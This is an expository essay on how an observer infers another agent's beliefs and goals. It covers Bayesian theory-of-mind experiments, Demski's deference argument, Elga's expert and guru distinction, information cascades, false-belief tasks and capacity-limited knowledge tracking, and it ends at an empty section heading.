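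The infants could have made this inference without attributing any belief to the figure. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) propose that one-year-olds relate an action to a goal and to the constraints of the situation, without representing mental states. On that reading, the infants inferred a fact about the world, and Bob's formula still applies with the obstacle in place of the belief. An infant who represented the figure as knowing about the obstacle would reach the same conclusion, so the looking times don't show which reading is right.

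Looking times can also be misleading. The other experiment by Csibra and colleagues tested whether infants would attribute a goal to an action they hadn't seen completed. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, note that infants might have looked longer at one ending just because it was more interesting to watch. Their replication controls for the amount of motion in the endings and adds a condition in which the event doesn't begin with a chase. It doesn't include the experiment with the hidden obstacle, which could have a similar problem.

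Older children can infer what a searcher knew. In *The Signature of All Things*, 35 children aged 4 to 6 looked at pictures of dressers with different drawers left open. They had to match a picture to the person who had opened the drawers, such as someone who had known exactly where an object was or someone who had only been playing. However, the children only had to match options that the experimenters gave them.

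Tauber and Steyvers (2011), in *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, tested the reverse inference, from an agent's actions and what it could see to its goal. They told 28 students that one of two animated figures was a cop and the other a robber, and asked which one was moving. The cop wanted to catch the robber, and the robber wanted to avoid the cop and get some loot. If the moving figure had a clear view of the other and went towards it, the students overwhelmingly said it was the cop. If a wall blocked the view, the same movement left them unsure, since a robber might unknowingly move towards a cop he hadn't seen. Models that took account of what the figure could see predicted the students' answers better than a model in which it knew everything. Bob uses the same kind of information when he bases his prior on whether Alice has looked down the corridors.

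### Sentences about beliefs

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge sentences that describe beliefs with everyday words like "thinks", "might" and "isn't sure". Participants watched a player move through a maze towards one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys might be inside closed boxes, so the boxes the player visited were evidence of where the player expected to find keys.

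Some people wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and others rated a selection of them. Ninety-four raters judged sentences about what the player believed at that moment, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty", and 104 judged sentences about what the player had believed at the start. Each rater saw 10 of the 20 animations, with two sentences for each, and rated how likely each sentence was to be true from 1 to 7. Some sentences were taken from other animations to include implausible ones. Raters also ticked the gems that the player might be after, so they again had to infer the goal.

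The model uses a language model to translate each sentence into a condition on the player's credences. "Believes" requires a credence of at least 0.75, "must" at least 0.95, and "might" at least 0.20. The Bayesian part of the model then calculates how strongly the player's moves support that condition.

The full model's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.76. When the player in the model already knew where all the keys were, the correlation fell to 0.10. A version in which the player couldn't plan to fetch keys, and only tried to move physically closer to the gem, reached 0.40 overall but only 0.07 for beliefs at the start. The low correlation is presumably because such a player has no reason to visit a box, so a visit is little evidence of what the player expected to find there. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the better of the two commercial language models tested, reached 0.52 at best, but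 it is now an old model and its result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

One animation shows how people treat beliefs that come in degrees. The player first walks away from box 3, and people tend to think the player believes it is empty. The player then opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3. People now doubt that the player thinks box 3 is empty. They also become slightly less confident that the player thought so at the start. This smaller change seems right, because the player may have been sure at first that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought box 2 was the better one to try first. Alice's left turn between equal corridors is ambiguous in the same way.

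### What a good fit shows

These results support the claim that people's judgements follow the Bayesian pattern, at least in small worlds with simple goals, but they don't show that people carry out the Bayesian calculation. In the 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues call theirs a "computational-level claim", a term from the vision scientist David Marr. Such a claim is about which problem people solve and what answer they reach, and leaves the steps open. Their program evaluates every combination of beliefs and desires at once. A person might instead first assume that the student had no particular expectation, use his whole path to work out what he likes, and then work out what he must have expected.

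People probably need some shortcut of this kind. Ying and colleagues restricted their model to a coarse set of possible beliefs, but it still had to consider up to several thousand combinations of goals, beliefs and maze states. In the largest cases, this took about 20 seconds of computing per player action. They describe it as a model of an ideal observer and leave open how people make these inferences.

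In the truck experiment, a method based on motion cues, quite unlike Bayesian inference, correlated with people's belief ratings as well as the Bayesian model did. Baker and colleagues point out that the cues predicted desires poorly, and that their belief predictions fell mostly into two clusters, whereas people's ratings were more finely graded. The cues also needed 48 new weights for the cart experiment and still did much worse there than the full model. Together, these results make the Bayesian account more plausible than the cues, but the belief ratings from the truck experiment alone give little reason to prefer either.

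A correlation also doesn't measure whether people change their minds by the right amount. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three cases, and people say 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The correlation is 1, although people move only half as far from 0.5 as they should. So even a very high correlation wouldn't show that an ordinary observer in Bob's place would arrive at 0.917 after one left turn.

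Averaging can also make all-or-nothing judgments look graded. If nine people out of ten are certain that Alice thinks the cheese is on the left, and the tenth is certain that she doesn't, their average is 0.9. That might match the model very well even though none of them gave a graded answer. The correlations in the truck, cart and maze experiments all use average ratings, so they are evidence about groups more than about any one observer.

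Several checks reduce the worry that the models match people's answers only because researchers fitted their parameters to those answers. All the models have such parameters, including the precision of the agent's choices and, in the maze study, the thresholds for words like "might". For the 2017 analysis, Baker and colleagues repeatedly fitted each model to some of the animations and tested it on the rest. Ying and colleagues report that their full model still beat its simplified versions when they chose its parameters adversarially. They also ran the model on their whole collection of sentences, most of which the raters had never seen. About 70 per cent of the time, the model gave a sentence a higher score with the animation it was written for than with another.

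All of these studies of beliefs measure agreement with human judges. The student with the food trucks is a shape on a screen and has no real belief about the Mexican truck to check participants' judgments against. Baker and colleagues suspect that observers judge well when someone is walking towards food, because people may really plan efficiently in such cases. They add that observers may expect the same efficiency in situations where human choices are much less rational. In those situations, a model could agree closely with human observers and share their mistakes about what the agent believes.

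## When the agent knows more than the observer

Demski claims that Bob needs no separate record of Alice's beliefs if she knows everything he knows and perhaps more. His argument takes up only a few sentences of "Vingean Agency", but it has four steps:

1. If Bob learned that Alice's credence in a claim was p, his own credence in it would become p.
2. Bob's credence in the claim is the average of the credences he would have on learning hers, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is.
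3. So his credence in the claim equals his expectation of hers.
4. So he has no need to track her beliefs separately from his own.

An expectation here is a probability-weighted average, as in expected utility. The first step is the *deference premise*. Deferring to someone here means adopting her credence whenever one learns it.

### Why the averages match

Bob has good reason to defer to Alice's credence if she has all of his evidence, and perhaps more, and if they would have the same credences given the same evidence. If her evidence brings her to a credence of 0.9, it would have brought him to 0.9 as well. Once he learns her credence, he can adopt it without knowing what she saw.

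Take the two hypotheses from the T-junction, on which Alice has a credence of 0.9 that the cheese is on the left or a credence of 0.9 that it is on the right. Bob might picture 100 occasions that look the same to him:

| | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice favours the left | 45 | 5 |
| Alice favours the right | 5 | 45 |

On the 50 occasions when Alice favours the left, the cheese is there 45 times, so Bob's credence should be 0.9 if he learns that hers is. If he learns that she favours the right, his credence in "left" should be 0.1. Before he learns anything, it is 0.5. In symbols, with A for Alice's credence in "left":

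P(left) = sum over p of P(A = p) × P(left | A = p) = sum over p of P(A = p) × p

The first equality holds for anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability. The second uses the deference premise to replace P(left | A = p) with p, which gives Bob's expectation of A, here 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The match survives Alice's left turn. At a precision of 3, the turn raises Bob's probability that she favours the left to 0.917, so his expectation of her credence becomes

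0.917 × 0.9 + 0.083 × 0.1 = 0.833

His own credence in "cheese left" also becomes 0.833, provided that the turn is evidence about the cheese only through what it reveals about her credence. This condition would fail if a smell too faint for Alice to notice sometimes made her turn towards the cheese. If Bob knew about this effect, he should be a little more confident in "cheese left" than he expects Alice to have been when she turned. But if Alice knew everything Bob knows, she would also know about the effect, and their credences would match again once she took her own turn into account.

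Demski specifies that the beliefs match "in expectation". Before the turn, Bob's expectation of Alice's credence is 0.5, although he is certain that it is either 0.9 or 0.1.

### A third path

Whether Bob needs a separate record is a further question, and a small change to the maze shows why. Suppose the maze also has a third path that is certain to lead to a smaller piece of cheese, worth 0.6. The piece on the left or right is still worth 1, and all the paths are the same length.

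If Bob had to choose, he would take the third path, since either side has an expected utility of only 0.5 for him. If he predicts Alice's choice using his own credences, he will expect her to take it too. But if Alice has a credence of 0.9 either way, she can get an expected utility of 0.9 by choosing the side she favours, so she never takes the third path if she makes no mistakes. Mistakes make the difference smaller, but at a precision of 10 she still takes the third path only 5 per cent of the time, while Bob's own credence would lead him to predict 58 per cent.

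The matching result can't correct this error. Suppose Alice always maximises, so she takes the third path if her credence in "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise picks a side. If there is now a 0.3 chance that she hasn't looked at the map and has a credence of 0.5, like Bob, the probability that she takes the third path rises from 0 to 0.3. Yet Bob's expectation of her credence is still 0.5. To predict her choice, he needs to know how far her credence is likely to be from 0.5, and he can't work that out from the average.

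So Bob must know that Alice is informed. He can store this as a fact in his own model of the world, such as "Alice has seen the map", without a separate model of where she thinks the cheese is. To predict her choice, he supposes that the cheese is on the left and concludes that she will probably go left, then does the same for the right. He therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 to each side and 0 to the third path. If she takes the third path, he learns that she probably didn't know where the cheese was, and his own credence that it is on the left stays at 0.5.

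This supports Demski's conclusion only if the beliefs Bob uses as a proxy for Alice's are read to include his beliefs about how well informed she is. He can't just ask what he would do in her place. Demski also claims that Bob expects Alice's acts to work at least as well as his own best plan. That holds here, since Bob's best plan is worth 0.6 and he expects hers to be worth 0.9.

The miners case in moral philosophy has the same structure. In the version in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010), ten miners are stuck in one of two shafts, A or B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live; if they block the other, all ten drown; if they block neither, one drowns. Kolodny and MacFarlane take the example from Derek Parfit, who credits a footnote in Donald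 Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980).

If each shaft is equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, and leaving both open saves nine. Leaving both open, the rescuers' third path, is clearly the right choice for them, even though they know that someone who knew where the miners were would never make it. This sure option is also better than Alice's was, so blocking a shaft makes sense only if a rescuer's credence that the miners are in it is above 0.9. Bob could therefore rule out her leaving both shafts open only if he thought she was very well informed.

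Kolodny and MacFarlane examine how this affects ordinary reasoning with "if". It seems right that if the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and that if they are in B, we ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, but we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that *modus ponens*, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid. Bob doesn't have to do this to predict what Alice will do. "If the cheese is on the left, Alice will go left" is probably true if Alice has seen the map, but not if she hasn't, so Bob only has to work out whether she has seen it.

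### Beliefs that Bob cannot use

In the comments on Demski's post, Richard Ngo objected that an observer can know what an expert believes without being able to use it. In his example, Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. Bob knows that Alice believes time and space are relative, but he doesn't understand what this means. He should therefore keep using Newton's physics to predict physical events, even where it contradicts her beliefs. Ngo suggested that Bob use a model of Alice's known beliefs to predict her actions in closely related matters, and his own picture of the world for everything else.

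Demski replied that Bob doesn't need the extra model. If Bob trusts Alice, he also believes that time and space are relative, even though he doesn't know what that means. He can predict her from his own beliefs, including this one. Demski admitted that we have no Bayesian account of the difference between believing something with and without understanding it. Another reader suggested that Bob could treat Newton's physics as an approximation and estimate from past experience how wrong it might be, which would let him keep using it without contradicting Alice.

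Demski compared the physicist to a car mechanic. A customer expects the mechanic to open the bonnet, get under the car and reach for a wrench, but can't say which of these a given repair will need. The customer shares the mechanic's belief that wrenches are often needed, but it is too vague for him to repair the car with. Demski doubts that keeping a separate list of mechanics' beliefs would save the customer any effort, and the list wouldn't give him the knowledge of cars that he lacks.

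Demski then thought of a harder case for his own view. In it, whenever Alice says that something is relative, she starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard. Bob can't even divide it into equations, so he has no claims to believe on her authority. To predict her, he needs a special rule that at such moments she writes strange symbols, often including the letter beta. This rule doesn't follow from his view of what would be best to do. Demski ended the comment unsure what to conclude.

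The whiteboard example does show that Bob can't always predict a better-informed agent from her goals and his own beliefs about the subject. But he has to remember a habit of Alice's rather than her belief, which he can't record because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. A separate record of her beliefs therefore wouldn't help him here either.

### Evidence that Alice has not seen

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, made a different objection, which was that another agent's beliefs can differ predictably from Bob's if he has seen evidence that, as far as he knows, the other agent hasn't. Kosoy added that Bob should allow that the other agent may have inferred the same thing from a pattern he isn't aware of, but he shouldn't be confident of it. She gave the example of an AI that had received no information from outside. However intelligent it was, it should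 struggle to work out some things we know about the world.

Suppose Bob finds a clue that he would see with probability 0.95 if the cheese were on the left and 0.05 if it were on the right. Alice hasn't seen it. She has her own separate evidence, which still leaves her with a credence of 0.9 in the correct side nine times out of ten. Bob's credence in "left" is now 0.95. His probability that she favours the left is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so his expectation of her credence is

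0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.79

The match no longer holds, which affects what Bob should predict. If Alice always maximises, she goes left with probability 0.86. If she had the clue too, she would always go left, because it would raise even a credence of 0.1 to 0.68. Bob will therefore be too sure of her next step if he forgets that only he has the clue. He can't fix this by ignoring the clue altogether, because he would then expect her credence to be 0.5 instead of 0.79. He needs the clue to judge what evidence she has probably seen, but he must leave it out when judging what she concludes from that evidence.

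If Bob then learned that Alice's credence was 0.1, he shouldn't copy it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, sets out what he should do instead. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that his local weather forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a probability of 5 per cent. He shouldn't adopt her figure, but he shouldn't ignore it either. His probability should be the one she would have if she knew about the seeding. As a formula, with X for whatever Bob knows and Alice doesn't:

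P(claim | Alice's credences are A) = A(claim | X)

In Elga's terms, someone who copies an adviser's credences treats her as an *expert*, and someone who follows this formula treats her as a *guru*. If Alice's credence is 0.1, Bob's should be 0.68, the credence she would reach if he showed her the clue.

Bob can therefore learn from Alice even when she lacks some of his evidence, but he has to mark which of his facts she doesn't have, which is called knowledge tracking. He still doesn't store a separate account of where she thinks the cheese is, because he can work out her likely credences from his own beliefs and these marks.

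### Deference in philosophy

Bas van Fraassen proposed a version of the deference premise in 1984, under the name *Reflection*, for a person's attitude to her own future credences. As Spohn (2023) states it, if you suppose that you will have certain probabilities tomorrow, your probabilities today on that supposition should be the same. Elga's "expert" adapts a term that Haim Gaifman used in 1988. The list of things people might defer to has grown since, and *Deference Done Right* includes highly rational agents, objective chances and evidential probabilities.

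Elga points out that copying someone's credences means trusting both her information and her judgement. One's future self may lack either. A man who knows that he will be drunk at midnight and sure he can drive perfectly shouldn't share that confidence now, because his judgement will be impaired. Someone who had sushi for breakfast shouldn't doubt it today just because he will have forgotten it in a year, since he has information now that he will have lost by then.

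Elga also thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealised cases. He would share his forecaster's confidence in snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. The deference premise requires Bob to adopt whatever credence Alice might have. Elga adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve that much trust, because one can't be certain of one's own ability to pick good advisers.

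*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) raises a more technical difficulty. It calls an expert *modest* if she isn't certain that her opinions are the ones worth deferring to. Suppose Bob learns exactly what a modest expert's credences are, and that she is the expert. He is now certain of something she isn't certain of, so he can't match all her credences. The deference premise therefore rules out deferring to anyone who might be modest, which is too strict.

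Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means that, for any decision, you would rather she made it for you using her credences than make it yourself using your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*, which requires your estimate of any quantity to be at least t once you learn that hers is at least t. Total Trust is weaker than copying her, and it doesn't imply that the averages match.

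One of their examples shows this, with the cheese in place of their two abstract possibilities. If the cheese is on the left, Alice's credence in "left" is 0.9, and if it is on the right, her credence is 0.2. Bob's initial credence in "left" is 0.5. He would let her choose, since her credence is closer to the truth than his in either case. But his expectation of her credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, not his own 0.5.

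The averages can also match when Bob shouldn't trust Alice at all. Suppose her credence in "left" is 0.2 if the cheese is there and 0.8 if it isn't. Bob's expectation of her credence is 0.5, equal to his own credence, although he knows that she always favors the wrong side. If she went left, he should go right. So the matching result alone doesn't justify dropping the record of her beliefs. Bob also needs the deference premise, which doesn't hold for this Alice.

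*Local Trust*, a post based on the same work, gives a more everyday example. A forecaster gives one of four probabilities of rain:

| Forecast | Share of days on which she gives it | Share of those days on which it rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

An observer who knows these figures has a credence of 0.40 in rain before hearing the forecast, while her forecasts average 0.417. He would still do better to let her decide any bet on rain than to decide it himself without hearing her forecast. If he hears her forecast 0.75, his own credence should be 0.70. Suppose she carries an umbrella whenever she puts the chance of rain above 0.72. To predict whether she will carry one today, he has to remember her 0.75 as well as his own 0.70. He therefore has reason to keep a separate record of someone's beliefs even when he would trust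 that person to decide for him.

Demski's Alice avoids the problem because she knows everything Bob knows. If Bob knew that it rained on only 70 per cent of the days when she was inclined to give a 75 per cent chance of rain, she would know that too and would say 70. The argument depends on this full assumption, and it isn't enough for Bob to think that she would choose better than he would.

### Acts as evidence about the world

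If Alice is informed, what she does is evidence about the cheese as well as about her beliefs. To use it, Bob needs the probability of a left turn given where the cheese is, and he gets this by way of what she might believe. If the cheese is on the left, she favours the left with probability 0.9, so she turns left with probability

0.9 × 0.917 + 0.1 × 0.083 = 0.83

If the cheese is on the right, the figure is 0.17. Bob started at 0.5, so Bayes' rule again gives him a probability of 0.83 that the cheese is on the left. He had to consider Alice's possible beliefs to calculate this, but they don't appear in the answer. This is how he can "simply conclude", as Demski puts it, that there is probably cheese on the left.

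Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, automate this kind of reasoning. They start with a diagram of what an agent knows at each decision, what she can do and what she wants. They assume that she takes her best act, which a program works out for every state of knowledge she might be in. The program then adds her acts to a *Bayesian network*, a model of which facts make others more or less probable, so that an observer can reason back from an act to its causes.

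In one fictional example, the United States gives its troops an anthrax vaccine but, for ethical reasons, has never run controlled trials of it. Iraq may have tested it. The United States starts with a credence of 0.8 that the vaccine works. It would be irrational for Iraq to buy anthrax unless it had found that the vaccine fails. To build an anthrax missile, Iraq would have to use an old weapons plant that is prone to fires, and American satellites can see a fire there. A fire is therefore strong evidence that Iraq is building the missile, and so that it has bought anthrax and knows the vaccine doesn't work. In the model, American confidence in the vaccine stays at 0.8 or above only if there is no fire.

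Milch and Koller assume that all the agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. One network can then represent everyone's beliefs. The program is given a list of the facts each agent has observed, and it computes her credence in anything else by updating the shared probabilities on that list. If the observer isn't sure whether an agent has observed something, the network can include that uncertainty too. This is close to what Bob needed for the third path, which was his own picture of the world and the probability that Alice had seen the map. Milch and Koller concede that it may be impractical to list every observation that has led two agents to disagree.

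Bob also has to be right about what Alice knows. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a second rescue, in which an adviser understands the flow of the water but doesn't know where the miners are. He knows that if nobody blocks a shaft, a clay wall will collapse and seal off A, sending all the water into B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft, so only one miner will drown whichever shaft they are in. He therefore advises blocking A. An observer who thought the adviser knew where the miners were would conclude that they were in A, but the advice is no evidence of that.

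### When observers copy one another

Bob may learn from several people. Suppose Carol and Dan each smell cheese on the left, and each smell is an independent clue that is right with probability 0.8. Carol and Dan each have a credence of 0.8, but if Bob learns both credences, his own should be 16/17, or about 0.94. Averaging theirs would leave him at 0.8, as if he had only one clue. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, finds a deeper problem with averaging. Someone who would adopt either of two forecasters' credences after hearing only that one can't always adopt a weighted average when the two differ.

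Independence is the important condition, and it fails when people watch each other. For example, people queue at the junction, each with one clue that is right with probability 0.8. They can see which way those ahead turned but not what they smelled, and anyone who thinks the sides equally likely goes the way her own clue points. Carol smells cheese on the left and goes left. Dan smells it on the left too and follows her. Erin smells it on the right, but she works out that Carol and Dan must both have smelled it on the left. Two clues for "left" and one against give her a credence of 0.8 in "left", so she goes left.

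Erin would have gone left whatever she smelled, so her turn is no evidence about where the cheese is. The person behind her is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. This is an *information cascade*. Nobody in the queue has made a mistake, but all the later clues go unused. If the cheese is on the right, there is a 4 per cent chance that Carol and Dan both smell it on the left and everyone follows them the wrong way.

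If Bob arrives after ten people have gone left and treats each turn as a separate clue, he will put the odds on "left" at about a million to one. The correct odds are 16 to 1, because only Carol's and Dan's turns are evidence. Bob is right to treat people's acts as evidence about the world, but he has counted the same evidence many times. Elga mentions that anyone weighing the opinions of many equally good judges must similarly consider how independently the judges reached their conclusions.

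To avoid this mistake, Bob has to know what each person had seen when she turned, including the turns of the people ahead of her. He often can't tell this from watching, but people can help by saying when they are only following someone else. *tools for deferring gracefully* recommends this, and describes deferring while pretending not to as the least respectable option. If Erin told Bob that she had smelled cheese on the right and gone left only because the others had, he could use the clue that her turn had hidden, and his credence in "left" would fall from 0.94 to 0.8.

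## When the agent may be mistaken

Alice sees the cheese at the end of the left-hand corridor and leaves to fetch a knife. While she is away, Bob watches someone move the cheese to the right-hand corridor. When Alice returns to the junction, Bob will predict that she turns right if he relies on his own belief about where the cheese is, but left if he relies on his record of her belief.

Bob is certain that the cheese is on the right. If he uses his own belief as a proxy for Alice's, the softmax rule with a precision of 3 gives her a 95 per cent chance of going right. If he has instead recorded that she is certain it is on the left, the rule gives her the same chance of going left. The argument that he needs no separate record of her beliefs no longer applies, because it assumed that she knows everything he knows.

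Psychologists call this a *false-belief task*. In a well-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the ball to a box, and the participant has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. Because Anne has moved the ball, the participant can't get the right answer just by saying where it is, as they could if it had stayed in the basket.

*Knowledge before Belief*, a 2020 review by Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, traces the interest in false beliefs to a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*. This is the ability to represent the mental states of others. Several philosophers, including Dennett, replied that the best evidence would be an animal's ability to represent a false belief.

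### Inferring a false belief

Bob can also reason in the other direction. Suppose he knows that the cheese is now on the right but doesn't know what Alice has seen. She may have seen it in its new place, seen it only in its old place, or never seen it. He thinks these are equally likely, and then she turns left.

| What Alice thinks | Probability of a left turn | Bob's probability after the turn |
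|---|---|---|
| The cheese is on the right | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| She has no idea | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The cheese is on the left | 0.95 | 0.64 |

When Alice was well informed, her left turn was evidence about where the cheese was. Here it changes only what Bob thinks about Alice, because he is already certain where the cheese is. If he were less certain, he would have to consider that he might be wrong. Suppose he only glimpsed the move and has a credence of 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. Alice has either just checked both corridors and knows where the cheese is, or hasn't looked since before the supposed move and still thinks it is on the left. If Bob thinks these equally likely, her left turn raises his probability that she is mistaken from 0.45 to 0.79, and his probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.10 to 0.17.

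Once Bob has attributed a false belief to Alice, he can predict more than her next step. She will walk to the end of the left corridor, look where the cheese used to be, find nothing and come back to try the right. Someone out for a stroll would have no particular reason to turn round there. But Alice would also come back if she had no idea where the cheese was, so her return shows that she was searching, not that she was mistaken. Bob can tell these two explanations apart more easily if the left path carries a larger penalty. With an extra penalty of 0.5, a left turn gives the false belief a probability of 0.81 and "no idea" a probability of 0.18.

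In *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind*, Persiani and Hellström describe an AI that manages a building and watches someone walk down a hallway. The AI knows which doors are closed, but the walker may not, so the AI shouldn't assume he knows what it knows when it works out where he is going. If he heads for a closed door without first taking its key, the AI can infer that he falsely believes the door is open.

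Their method looks for beliefs and goals that make the observed steps efficient. It gives a plan a score of exp(shortest possible length − actual length), where both lengths depend on what the walker believes. If he thinks the door is open, walking straight to it wastes no steps and scores 1. If he thinks it is locked, and going back for the key now makes his route six steps longer than getting it first, the best plan that includes the steps he has already taken scores exp(−6), or about 0.002. The false belief that the door is open explains his walk much better, even though the AI knows the door is closed.

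### Two ways to keep track

Four situations are worth separating, because an observer can handle some of them without recording what Alice believes.

| Alice's state | What happened | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She saw the cheese on the left, and it is still there | Goes left and finds it |
| Ignorance | She never saw the cheese | Goes either way |
| False belief | She saw it on the left, and someone moved it to the right | Goes left and finds nothing |
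| Accidentally true belief | She saw it on the left, and someone took it away and put it back | Goes left and finds it |

Philosophers often call accidentally true beliefs *Gettier cases*, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge. In an example used by Phillips and colleagues, John believes he has a house key in his jacket pocket. The key he put there fell out at once, but another, which he has forgotten, is in the other pocket. His belief is true only by luck, and most people would hesitate to call it knowledge. It is less obvious that Alice stops knowing where the cheese is when someone briefly picks it up. Either way, she goes left, as she would if nobody had touched it, so Bob can predict what she does without deciding whether she still knows.

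If Bob uses knowledge tracking, he has tagged "the cheese is on the left" as a fact that Alice also knows. When the cheese moves without her seeing, he removes the tag. He can't replace it with a note that she thinks the cheese is on the left, because he can tag only things he takes to be true. So he treats her as ignorant and predicts that she could go to either side. If the cheese then returns to its old place, he doesn't restore the tag, since Alice hasn't seen anything new. He therefore makes the same poor prediction when her belief is accidentally true as when it is false.

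With belief tracking, Bob keeps a separate record of "Alice thinks the cheese is on the left" and doesn't change it until she sees or hears something. This gives the right prediction in all four situations. But Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) point out in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* that a complete copy of someone else's model of the world could take as much memory as one's own.

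As a compromise, Bob could remember where the cheese used to be and that Alice saw it there, and work out her false belief from these two facts. But he would save little, because he would be storing an old location that is useful to him only for predicting Alice.

Knowledge tracking does have one kind of flexibility. Bob can record that Alice knows where the cheese is when he doesn't know himself, and he has already done this with the map.

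Knowledge is *factive*, meaning that nobody can know something untrue. According to Foster (2026), in *The Pluralistic Evolution of Mindreading*, this makes knowledge simpler to track, because the observer doesn't have to understand that appearances can differ from reality. Many researchers now think that knowledge attribution came before belief attribution, both in evolution and in child development.

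### An observer with limited capacity

Quillien and Taylor-Davies ask which kind of record is best for an observer who can process only a limited amount of information. In their task, someone puts an item into one of several closed boxes at random, and the agent may or may not see which. Someone may then move the item, always out of the agent's sight, to a randomly chosen box, which may be the one it was already in. The agent picks a box and gets a reward if the item is in it. The observer has seen everything and has to predict the agent's choice.

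The agent follows the softmax rule. In their supplement, Quillien and Taylor-Davies set the value of the item at 1 and the precision at 3, the same values Bob has been using. With three boxes, an agent who saw the hiding picks the box where she last saw the item 91 per cent of the time. She never suspects that anyone has moved it. An agent who saw nothing picks at random.

The observer already knows where the item is now. Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that he keeps track of this for his own purposes, perhaps because he wants the item himself, so he can use it in his prediction at no extra cost. He has to spend capacity on anything else he records. Three facts could help: whether the agent saw the hiding, whether anyone moved the item, and which box it was in at first. Call these facts X and the observer's record of them Z. Call the agent's choice Y and the item's true location S. The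 best record is the one that solves this problem:

maximise I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

Here I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. I(Y; Z | S) is how much the record improves a prediction made by someone who already knows where the item is. I(X; Z) is how much of the original scene the record preserves, and C is the observer's capacity, the most he can preserve. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that evolution, development or learning has approximately solved this problem, and that the observer uses the result rather than solving the problem in his head.

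The main example has three boxes, a 0.2 chance that the agent sees the item being hidden and a 0.05 chance that someone moves it. The agent is therefore ignorant 80 per cent of the time and knows where the item is 19 per cent of the time. She has a false belief only one time in 150 and an accidentally true belief one time in 300.

These figures are enough to calculate the resources the observer would need to keep different records without errors, and how much of the possible improvement in prediction each record would give him.

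| What the observer records | Bits needed | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Whether the agent knows where the item is | 0.70 | 94% |
| Whether she knows, plus her belief if someone has moved the item | 0.80 | 100% |
| Her belief whenever she has one | 1.04 | 100% |

A tag for "she knows" doesn't have to specify the box, because the observer can look that up in his own model of the world. Recording her belief every time mostly repeats what he has already stored. This repetition takes more memory as the number of boxes grows, since there are more beliefs she might have. Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that with five boxes, the best record jumped from two possible entries, "knows" and "doesn't know", to seven as capacity increased, adding one for each box. A preliminary analysis in their supplement suggests that belief tracking also takes more work when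 the observer turns his record into a prediction.

### What the observers predict

Quillien and Taylor-Davies compare observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the four situations.

| Situation | Where the agent usually goes | Capacity 0 | Capacity 0.5 | Capacity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The item's box | Leans towards the item's box | Favours the item's box more strongly | Expects the item's box |
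| Ignorance | Any box | Leans towards the item's box | Close to even | Even |
| False belief | The item's first box | Leans towards the item's present box | Close to even, with a slight lean towards the item's present box | Expects the first box |
| Accidentally true belief | The item's box | Leans towards the item's box | Close to even | Expects the item's box |

The zero-capacity observer records nothing, so he makes the same prediction every time. An ignorant agent picks the item's box a third of the time. One who saw the hiding picks it about 88 per cent of the time, allowing for the occasional move. His probability that the agent will go to the item's box is therefore

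0.8 × 0.333 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.44

and he gives each of the other boxes 0.28.

The observer with a capacity of 0.5 tracks whether the agent knows where the item is. He can't do this perfectly, because that would take 0.70 bits, and his errors make him still lean slightly towards the item's present box when the agent has a false belief. The observer with a capacity of 1 can predict as well as possible, but can't record the agent's belief every time. When moves are rare, as they are here, the best high-capacity observers mostly record whether the agent knows where the item is, and record what she believes only when someone has moved it.

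Oddly, the observer with a capacity of 0.5 does worse on accidentally true beliefs than the observer with none. Even a perfect knowledge tracker would give the item's box a probability of only 0.33, compared with 0.44 for the observer who records nothing, although the agent goes there 91 per cent of the time. The tracker's probability is low because the item moved while the agent wasn't looking. Lowering the probability for this reason is usually sensible, and accidentally true beliefs are so rare that the error hardly affects the tracker's average.

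### When knowledge tracking stops paying

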